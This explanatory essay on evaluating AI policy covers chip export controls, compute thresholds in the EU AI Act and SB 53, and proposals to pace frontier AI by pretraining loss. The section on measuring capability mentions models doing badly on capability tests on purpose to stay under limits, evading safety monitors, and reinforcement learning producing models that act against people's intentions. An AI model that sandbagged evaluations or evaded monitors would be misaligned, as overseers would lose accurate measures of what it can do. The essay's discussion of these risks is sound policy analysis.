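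The lag between the best Chinese and American models is closer to what most people mean by a lead in AI. Chinese models seem to be some months behind, while Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. Chinese developers can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, renting or smuggling better ones, and training more efficiently. But the lag in models doesn't measure how many people or AI agents each country can serve at once. A Chinese company might match an American model a few months later but lack the chips to serve all its customers.

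These figures provide little information about the Chinese military. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates security threats using public records, traced restricted Nvidia chips that had probably reached Chinese universities and research institutions. Some such institutions do military work, but a purchase record rarely shows what a chip is for. The armed forces might need only a few thousand chips for their most important projects, and the government could give them priority. The controls could therefore hold back Chinese companies considerably without denying the military any chips it wants.

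### What earlier controls did to American suppliers

The study by Crosignani and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has one of the better causal designs in this field. It examines an older kind of control, in which the Commerce Department lists a foreign company and American firms then need a licence to sell it certain goods. The stock-market data cover listings from 2010 to 2022, so the study does not test the October 2022 rules on AI chips.

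For each Chinese company the department listed, the researchers compared its American suppliers with American exporters to China whose customers were not listed. They matched firms by industry and size and used a form of difference-in-differences over the three years before and after each listing. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the listings.

The suppliers complied and went further than the rules required. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and began 60 to 68% fewer new ones. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared future listings, or that other customers would pass the goods on. Within three years, the suppliers had not replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or friendly countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, relative to similar firms.

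The 156 suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than expected from general market movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion.

The choice of which suppliers to include may have made the estimates for revenue and employment larger. The researchers left out 17 of the 156 suppliers because the first listing of their customer had not produced the largest fall in their share price. This tends to select firms that the listing hurt more. They report that including all 156 gives similar but less precise results.

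The study also found that listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers, but their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly because they found new Chinese ones. Their existing suppliers from other countries earned more revenue. For example, Chinese companies bought more machines from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing equipment, until the Netherlands restricted those sales under American pressure. The number of suppliers doesn't measure how good the replacements were, so the listed companies may still have ended up with worse technology.

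### Did the controls speed up China's own industry?

Critics of the controls say they pushed China to build the industry that the United States wanted to hold back. The best evidence for this is the switch to Chinese suppliers, because Crosignani and colleagues measured it by comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones. Critics also cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that American controls boosted innovation in China. Huawei's sales and forecasts are consistent with this view. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

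A related argument is that the shortage of chips led Chinese developers to use them more efficiently. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that efficiency gains eroded the advantage the controls had created. They cite the Chinese company Tencent, which powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, chips that were legal to export at the time. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) similarly describes Chinese developers adapting through efficient models and better software, though it also finds that the controls raised their costs.

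The opposing view is that most of this would have happened anyway. Beijing's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, predates the chip controls by years, and an article on Today in the Markets credits it with much of the groundwork for China's progress in chips. Demand for AI chips has grown everywhere, so Huawei's sales would probably have risen without the controls. Efficiency gains are especially hard to attribute to the controls. Gupta and colleagues themselves present Tencent's model as an example of broader gains in machine learning, and American developers who can buy any chip also save a lot of money by training efficiently.

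There is also good evidence that the controls held Chinese chipmaking back. According to Epoch AI, the limits on advanced chip-printing machines will keep China's leading manufacturer from making transistors denser than a 5-nanometre process allows until at least the end of the decade. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei probably gained customers because of the chip controls, but the equipment controls limited what it could make for them.

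To settle the dispute, an evaluator would need to know how China would have developed, with the same industrial plan and AI boom, if its companies could have bought any chip and any chipmaking machine. No other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare Chinese makers of AI chips with Chinese makers of simpler chips that the controls did not cover, before and after October 2022. But the AI boom mainly raised demand for AI chips, and Beijing may have shifted subsidies towards their makers because of the controls. Comparing the efficiency of Chinese and American AI developers would be even harder, because they read each other's papers and better methods soon spread to both.

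### A policy that keeps changing

An evaluator would also have to decide which version of the policy to study.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts its most advanced AI chips; Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 to stay within the rules |
| October 2023 | The US restricts those chips as well |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which limits chip exports to most of the world |
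| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20 |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration withdraws the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restrictions; China later restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 |
| January 2026 | The US begins to review H200 licences case by case |
| August 2026 | The first H200s arrive under China's own import licences |
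| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China |

Even the starting date for a study of the controls is debatable. The A800 and H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the restricted chips and differed mainly in their slower connections to other chips, so a study that began in October 2022 would include a year in which Chinese companies could legally buy close substitutes. Smuggling also seems to have grown after the US restricted those substitutes. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024.

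Some of the later rules hardly had time to have an effect. The diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers, which Brookings describes as no restrictions for allies, essentially a ban for countries such as China, and quantity limits and paperwork for everyone else. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the administration withdrew the rule before its main requirements took effect and did not replace it. Its effects, if any, came from companies preparing for it. The H20 restrictions led Nvidia to write off billions of dollars of unsold stock, but they lasted only about three months, much too short a time for any effect on the quality of Chinese models to show. Stockpiles also make it harder to tell when controls had an effect, since Huawei could keep building chips in 2025 from parts it had collected earlier.

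The H200 decision also makes the controls harder to evaluate, because Washington loosened them partly in response to Huawei's apparent success. If researchers later find that looser controls coincided with rapid growth in Chinese chipmaking, the growth may have caused the loosening. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would instead attribute the growth to the loosening.

The H200 might have been a natural test of whether Chinese buyers would return to American chips once they could. The US attached conditions, including a 25% tariff and testing in an American laboratory, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would still allow Chinese buyers almost a million chips. Beijing then limited the imports itself. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues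 that the chips came too late for Nvidia because domestic ones had taken over the market. The low number of deliveries could mean that Beijing concluded from the American controls that it could not rely on foreign chips, or that it had always meant to protect Huawei once Huawei's products were good enough.

In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and had no current plans to ship more. It did not explain why, so an evaluator can't tell whether American policy, Chinese policy or weak demand ended the sales. At the hearing in December, Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

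Location checks on exported chips may provide better data. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the present controls govern sales and don't verify where chips end up. Investigators have had to reconstruct smuggling from shipping and payment records months or years later. In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business on charges of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks, advanced in Congress in March 2026. The checks would give evaluators a much more reliable count of diverted chips, although they would probably miss most of those already in China and wouldn't show who was renting the chips that stayed abroad.

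## What happens when a metric becomes a target?

When a metric carries a penalty or a reward, companies and others subject to it are likely to adjust to the metric, as Nvidia did with its A800 and H800 chips. American officials had used a few technical features of a chip as a proxy for how much it would help China, and Nvidia changed those features just enough to stay within the export limits.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

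Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The Bank had found that it could predict the demand for money fairly well from incomes and interest rates. When it began to rely on this relationship to control the money supply, the predictions failed. Goodhart concluded that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

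The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. He thought the main effect of President Nixon's campaign against crime, for example, was that police recorded fewer crimes and classed others as less serious. Goodhart's law is about the number becoming a worse guide, while Campbell's adds that the work itself can get worse, as when teachers drop everything that isn't in the exam.

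Several things can go wrong, and they need different remedies. Sometimes the metric was only loosely related to the aim from the start. Suppose a government ranks AI developers by a safety test, and half of the variation in scores comes from luck, such as which questions were included. A company that scores 20 points above average is then likely to be only about 10 points better than average at what the test measures. The government has rewarded luck along with safety, even though nobody has cheated or changed their behaviour.

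In other cases the metric was a good guide until people began to aim for it. A short wait in an emergency department may be a sign of a well-run hospital. If the government then orders every hospital to shorten that wait, managers can do so without falsifying any records, by moving nurses from other wards. A short wait is then no longer much evidence that the rest of the hospital is well run.

People can also game a metric, which means improving the number without improving what it stands for. Audits help against gaming, but not when honest effort has broken the link between the metric and the aim, because the auditors will find every figure correct. Someone has to check separately whether the metric still predicts the outcome.

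### Waiting times in English hospitals

The best-known study of these effects in public services is Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), about England's National Health Service. From 2001 the government rated hospitals and ambulance services each year from zero to three stars, largely on whether they met a few key targets, many of them for waiting times. It published the ratings, and chief executives of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs.

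The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 the figure was 5.3%, even though more people were coming. Ambulance services had for years had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but performance jumped once the target counted towards the star ratings.

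Ambulance services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. At about a third of the services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.

Patients could suffer even when nobody falsified anything. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite an estimate that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

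Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because the government had few independent checks on the data. Later research suggests that much of it was. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated that the four-hour target reduced deaths among the patients it affected by 14%, though it also led doctors to admit more people to hospital.

A target can therefore distort decisions and still do good. But the researchers could show this only because they had data on deaths, which hospitals can't easily manipulate. Evaluators of frontier AI laws have no comparable outcome to count, so they would have trouble telling whether a target was useful.

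### Why compute thresholds drift

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so legislators have used training compute as a proxy. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and it requires developers of such models to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 FLOP.

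A developer can estimate compute before training begins. For most language models, a good approximation for the main stage of training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP, about California's threshold. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, in which case only that part counts.)

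The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed for a given result after t years is the original amount divided by 6^t:

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same result | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
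|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the threshold | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

At this rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP can be reached with less compute than the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The estimated rate is uncertain, and the timing depends heavily on it. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, just enough for the EU's rules to apply.

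Meanwhile, companies are training more large models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They expected total AI compute to grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models, and split that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Public estimates in April 2025 put about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

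| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These numbers show how a fixed threshold can cover too many models and still miss capable ones, though they aren't forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Some models will be sold only in China, for example, and regulators can change the thresholds. An EU official in 2028 might have to supervise well over a hundred models, many of them far behind the leaders. A developer could also train a new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched a 2026 model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new model would fall below both thresholds.

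Whether a hundred models is too many depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to catch every model that could, say, help someone build a weapon, they should lower the threshold over time, because developers need less and less compute to build such a model. If they want to watch the few most advanced models, whose risks nobody knows yet, they should raise it as the largest training runs grow, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

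Changes in training methods can also break the link between compute and capability more abruptly. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the later stages in which a model learns skills such as reasoning through a problem. Epoch AI expected the old pattern of rising compute to return within a year or so, because companies were expanding post-training so fast that it would soon make up a large part of their total compute.

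### Claude models below California's threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that this was far less than outsiders had assumed. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training.

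Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, at first guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If they are among the models below the threshold, as he now thinks likely, his guess was at least three times too high. Part of the error may come from his assumption that Anthropic used 8-bit numbers. He now suspects it used 16-bit ones, which take longer to process. Two companies can run the same chips for the same time and perform very different numbers of operations, depending on the number format, and SB 53 makes no adjustment for this.

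SB 53 still applies to Anthropic despite the disclosure. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one that it intends to take past that threshold. Anthropic said only that *most* of its 2026 models were below the threshold, and Nesov thinks its largest, Mythos and Fable, may well be above it. Since Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million a year, it has to publish a safety framework and follow it.

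However, several of SB 53's duties apply to particular models. The framework must cover the company's "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The safety incidents companies must report also involve frontier models. A Claude model below the threshold could therefore be one of the most capable in the world and still be exempt from all of these duties, though Anthropic might publish the same information anyway.

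SB 53 addresses one way a model could fall below the threshold. If a developer modifies an earlier model, the law adds the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the compute for the original training run. The definition doesn't mention the compute used for a larger model when a developer trains a smaller one on its answers.

The gap is larger for newcomers. A company that trained equally capable models with as little compute as Anthropic, and had never used more, would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The EU's lower threshold might still cover its models, but Anthropic hasn't said how far below 10^26 operations its own were, except that many used "considerably less".

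backslashN sees a similar problem for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. If a dangerous model takes less compute than negotiators assumed, somebody could train it on a cluster that nobody is watching. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. By his own rough guesses, it would still take about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0 using the best methods available in 2026.

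### A speed limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for a better metric for a different purpose, to tell when a company is developing its models too fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the leading developers to coordinate on "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most capable models. To do this, they would need to agree on how to judge what is too fast.

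On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

Here p(1) is the probability the model gave to the token that came first, and so on for N tokens. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss would be (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, in this case 4, so the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

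OpenAI also published the losses of its own models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and more recent models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which they would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

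A limit on loss has an important advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it wouldn't drift as pretraining becomes more efficient. If a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the model's loss falls even though its compute doesn't rise. There is also some evidence that loss tracks ability. Du et al. (2024) found that language models of different sizes performed equally well on various tasks if they had the same pretraining loss, and that some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain level. But those models shared the same training data, architecture and way of splitting text into tokens, none of which competing companies share.

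Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own losses in return. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for such things as solving problems correctly. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks:

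| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from outside pretraining, though pretraining has since improved quickly again.

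In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure how much a limit on loss would miss. He fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (with a range from 35% to 75%), so a limit on loss might at most halve the speed of progress.

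Ivanov warns that this may not hold for closed models or under an actual limit. The 19 models come from a period when companies could improve pretraining freely. If they couldn't, they would put more money and staff into post-training, and progress at a fixed loss might speed up. Progress could also slow if post-training eventually needs better pretrained models.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports his argument that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that this is possible and suggest having technical auditors read the training code and data, and test models for capabilities that a company has hidden. Even honest auditors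 and companies might disagree about whether a developer is gaming the limit if it adopts a new training objective for good reasons and that also changes its loss.

Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit would do what Campbell warned of and make AI development itself more dangerous.

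A fourth problem is comparing companies whose models split text differently. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, and one that splits it in two has a loss of 0.6. Comparing loss per token would make Anthropic seem much closer to the limit. This is fairly easy to fix by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Ivanov adjusted for tokens in his study, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared set of test texts.

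Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while the limit was in force, companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Somebody could leak or steal these methods, and if the limit ended, a company could apply them all at once and quickly make up the lost ground. They favour the proposal on balance, because it would gain time and the companies could improve it later, but they would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining.

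### Measuring capability, research and oversight

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear. Test scores would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, for instance. But a company that wanted to stay below a limit could manipulate its scores by letting its models do badly on the test. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, where they could check models that the public never sees.

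Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute among uses. Anthropic has published a snapshot of all three. It expects the figures to change if companies agree to slow down, and plans to let several independent organisations verify them.

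The share of research that AI performs is a loose proxy for how fast the research moves. An AI system could write most of a company's code without making research much faster, if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. It could also remove the main bottleneck while doing only a small share of the work. A company under pressure to keep the share low could have people formally approve each step that an AI system had planned and carried out.

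Outsiders also have trouble checking such figures. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually good access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers couldn't see most of the evidence behind them. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

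Measuring how AI companies allocate compute requires defining each kind of work. If an agreement limits the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, they will want to classify that work as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that would still work when companies relabel what they do. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then companies couldn't spend the rest of their compute on safety. Exceptions make the limit more useful, but each one also gives companies another way to get around it.

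IFP, an American think tank, suggests using such measures as triggers. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources into new applications of AI or into making automated research safer. This avoids slowing companies down before there is a reason to, but it works only if somebody can tell promptly that a company has crossed a threshold.

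### Why use compute thresholds at all?

Compute thresholds have practical advantages that the alternatives mostly lack. Compute takes little extra work to measure, because companies already track how many chips they use and for how long. Companies also know roughly, before training a model, how much compute it will need, so a law can require safety work before the model exists. Test scores come only after most of the training is done. An inspector with access to a company's records can check the compute figure with little room for dispute, whereas experts can argue for months about whether a model is dangerous. Outsiders know little about these figures, as the surprise over Claude shows, but a regulator could demand them.

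A compute threshold is also easier to defend as a filter than as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and other evidence to decide what the developer must do about them. If a model crosses the threshold and turns out to be harmless, its developer has only had to do some tests and paperwork. But a filter does nothing about the models it misses, and efficiency gains make those models more common.

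One remedy is a relative threshold. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the rule would apply from 10^26. They expect the number of models above a fixed threshold to keep growing, while this rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady workload that regulators could plan for.

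But a relative threshold suits only a law about the most advanced models. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and the law might no longer cover its competitors' next models, even if they were no safer. The regulator would also have to know how much compute the largest training run used, which companies usually keep secret. Legislators could instead lower a fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient, or require an agency to review it regularly, but lowering it would bring more small developers under the law.

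Using several metrics together can make rules harder to avoid, depending on how the law combines them. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold, so a company can escape them by staying below either one. The EU's Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark performance and number of users. To avoid the rules, a developer would have to keep all of these low, which would leave it with a model of little value. However, this approach gives companies less certainty, because they can't tell from one number whether the law will cover them.

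Bevan and Hood recommended making assessments less predictable, so that managers could not concentrate on the few things they knew inspectors would measure. A legal threshold has to be public, because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. But a regulator could choose at random which records to inspect, or keep some of its tests secret until a model is finished.

Legislators can also base duties on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes criteria such as a company's spending on AI research and development. The duties would then cover all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally and those below any compute threshold. A company would also find it much harder to reduce this spending than to reduce the compute for a single model, because it would fall behind its competitors.

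SB 53 already does some of this with its revenue threshold, though revenue is probably a worse choice than spending. A start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a very capable model and not count as a large developer. A spending threshold would catch that company but miss a small group that had copied the leaders' methods cheaply. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, there will be more groups like that, and a law meant to cover them would need a criterion based on what their models can do.

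## Who chooses the metrics, and what do evaluations cost politically?

The people who choose how to judge an AI policy often stand to lose from an unflattering result. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly outside AI, in fields such as welfare, education and road safety.

### Administrators who cannot afford an honest result

Several years before he formulated Campbell's law, Donald Campbell argued in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that politicians tend to advocate a reform as though it were certain to work, and then can't tolerate learning that it failed. He called officials in this position "trapped administrators." They usually prefer evaluations whose results they can control, and they benefit from ambiguous evidence because it gives them more say over what the public hears.

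Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, where road deaths reached a record 324 in 1955. Governor Abraham Ribicoff began unusually severe enforcement, deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell looked at more years of data and found that deaths had often changed by about as much without any crackdown. Governors are also most likely to act after an exceptionally bad year, and the year after that will usually be closer to normal whatever they do. Campbell thought the crackdown had done some good, but that at least part of the fall would have happened anyway. A legislature that passes an AI law after a spate of incidents could easily make the same mistake a year later, by crediting the law with the whole of any fall in incidents.

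Campbell also gave ironic advice to administrators who need a favourable report. They could collect testimonials from grateful participants, or compare people who finished a training course with people who dropped out, which makes the course look effective because those who finished were more determined. Similarly, comparing AI companies that signed a government pledge with companies that didn't could make the pledge look effective because the signatories were already more cautious.

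Donald Campbell wanted politicians to commit themselves to a problem instead of a solution. A minister could say that AI-enabled fraud is serious, that the government will try policy A for five years, and that it will switch to policy B if fraud hasn't fallen. The minister could then find out that policy A had failed without suffering serious political damage. The approach is sensible, but a rival who promises a certain cure may well win more votes.

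### When ignorance pays

The economist Lant Pritchett made a related argument in *It Pays to Be Ignorant* (2002), which tries to explain why rigorous evaluations of public programmes are so rare. In his model, advocates sincerely believe in their programme but need money from people who are less convinced. A credible estimate of what the programme achieves could lose them that support.

Some invented numbers show the logic. Suppose a programme has a budget of 60 as long as nobody evaluates it. A good result would raise the budget to 80, and a finding of no effect would cut it to 10. If p is the chance of a good result, the programme's head gains from an evaluation only if:

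80p + 10(1 − p) > 60

p > 50/70 ≈ 71%

A head who thinks a good result is 60% likely would still prefer not to have an evaluation, because she expects a budget of 52 after one.

Here p is the chance that a study *finds* an effect, which is lower than the chance that there is one. If the head is 90% sure that the programme works, but the study would detect a real effect only 70% of the time, p is about 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and she would still refuse. AI policies are especially likely to get weak studies, because they often cover few companies or target rare harms. Their defenders can therefore have good reason to fear an evaluation even if they have nothing to hide.

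She would also need a higher chance of a good result if the programme is already popular. With a budget of 75 before any evaluation, she would need a 93% chance, while with a budget of 30 she would need only 29%. Officials will therefore be least willing to test the policies that people already believe in.

Heads of programmes are much keener on evaluations they control. Suppose a friendly evaluator always reports success if the programme works, and also does so three quarters of the time if it doesn't. If the programme has a 60% chance of working, the chance of a favourable report is:

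0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90%

The head now expects a budget of 73 and agrees to the evaluation. But a favourable report raises the chance that the programme works only slightly, to 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 67%. Legislators who understood this would not raise the budget to 80. A good result from an independent evaluator would be much more convincing, but the head could no longer arrange for the result to be good.

An independent evaluator won't help if she can still refuse evaluation, because she will refuse if her chance of a good result is 60%. Compulsory evaluation removes that choice, but it also lowers her expected budget from 60 to 52, which gives her a reason to lobby against the requirement or for an easier test. Legislators could achieve some of the same effect by giving less money to unevaluated programmes. If they cut the unevaluated budget from 60 to 45, she would need only a 50% chance of a good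 result, so she would volunteer.

It also matters who decides whether to publish the results. Campbell was encouraged by American figures on unemployment and the cost of living, which had embarrassed the administrations that published them. Statistical agencies now release such figures on a fixed schedule, so politicians can't hold back the ones they dislike. By contrast, under New York's law on hiring software, some employers paid for a bias audit, saw the result and then declined to post it.

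### Evaluation as a political act

Carol Weiss, an American researcher who studied how governments use evaluations, thought evaluators were often naive about politics. In a 1973 essay, excerpted in Context Matters' *Evaluation takes place in a political context*, she pointed out that programmes come out of political bargaining and remain under pressure from supporters and opponents. Evaluators' reports have to compete with everything else that matters to politicians.

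Weiss thought people were least aware that an evaluation is itself a political statement. Evaluating one programme and not another treats only the first as open to question. Evaluators also usually accept the programme's official goals. Economists who ask what a privacy law cost companies, for example, are assuming that the law is what needs justifying, when they could equally ask what people lost in the years without it.

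She thought evaluators would be more useful if they understood the interests around them, not that they should give up. But even a good evaluation may change little. Weiss observed in *Evaluation for Decisions* that evaluators expect their findings to influence decisions and are often disappointed. New York's Comptroller persuaded the city to accept most of his office's recommendations on the hiring law, but could not persuade it to fully investigate the potential violations his auditors had found.

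### Why laws have vague aims

A law is harder to evaluate when its aim is vague, but legislators often have good reason to keep it vague. They need votes from colleagues who want different things, and a vague aim lets all of them support the same text.

The EU's AI Act, for instance, aims to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. A member of the European Parliament who wants more AI in business and one who wants less discrimination in hiring can both vote for those aims. If the Act had specified how much innovation Europe should give up for a given reduction in discrimination, one of them might have voted against it. Legislators may sometimes have to leave such trade-offs vague to pass a law.

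The people who carry out the law then have to decide what to measure. The AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", but gives no number. European standards bodies are supposed to supply much of the technical detail, and their committees include employees of companies the standards will affect. In New York, the City Council wrote a law about tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The enforcement department interpreted this phrase to depend on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score, which left many employers free to consider themselves exempt. California's SB 53 leaves even more to the companies, which write the safety frameworks that the state holds them to.

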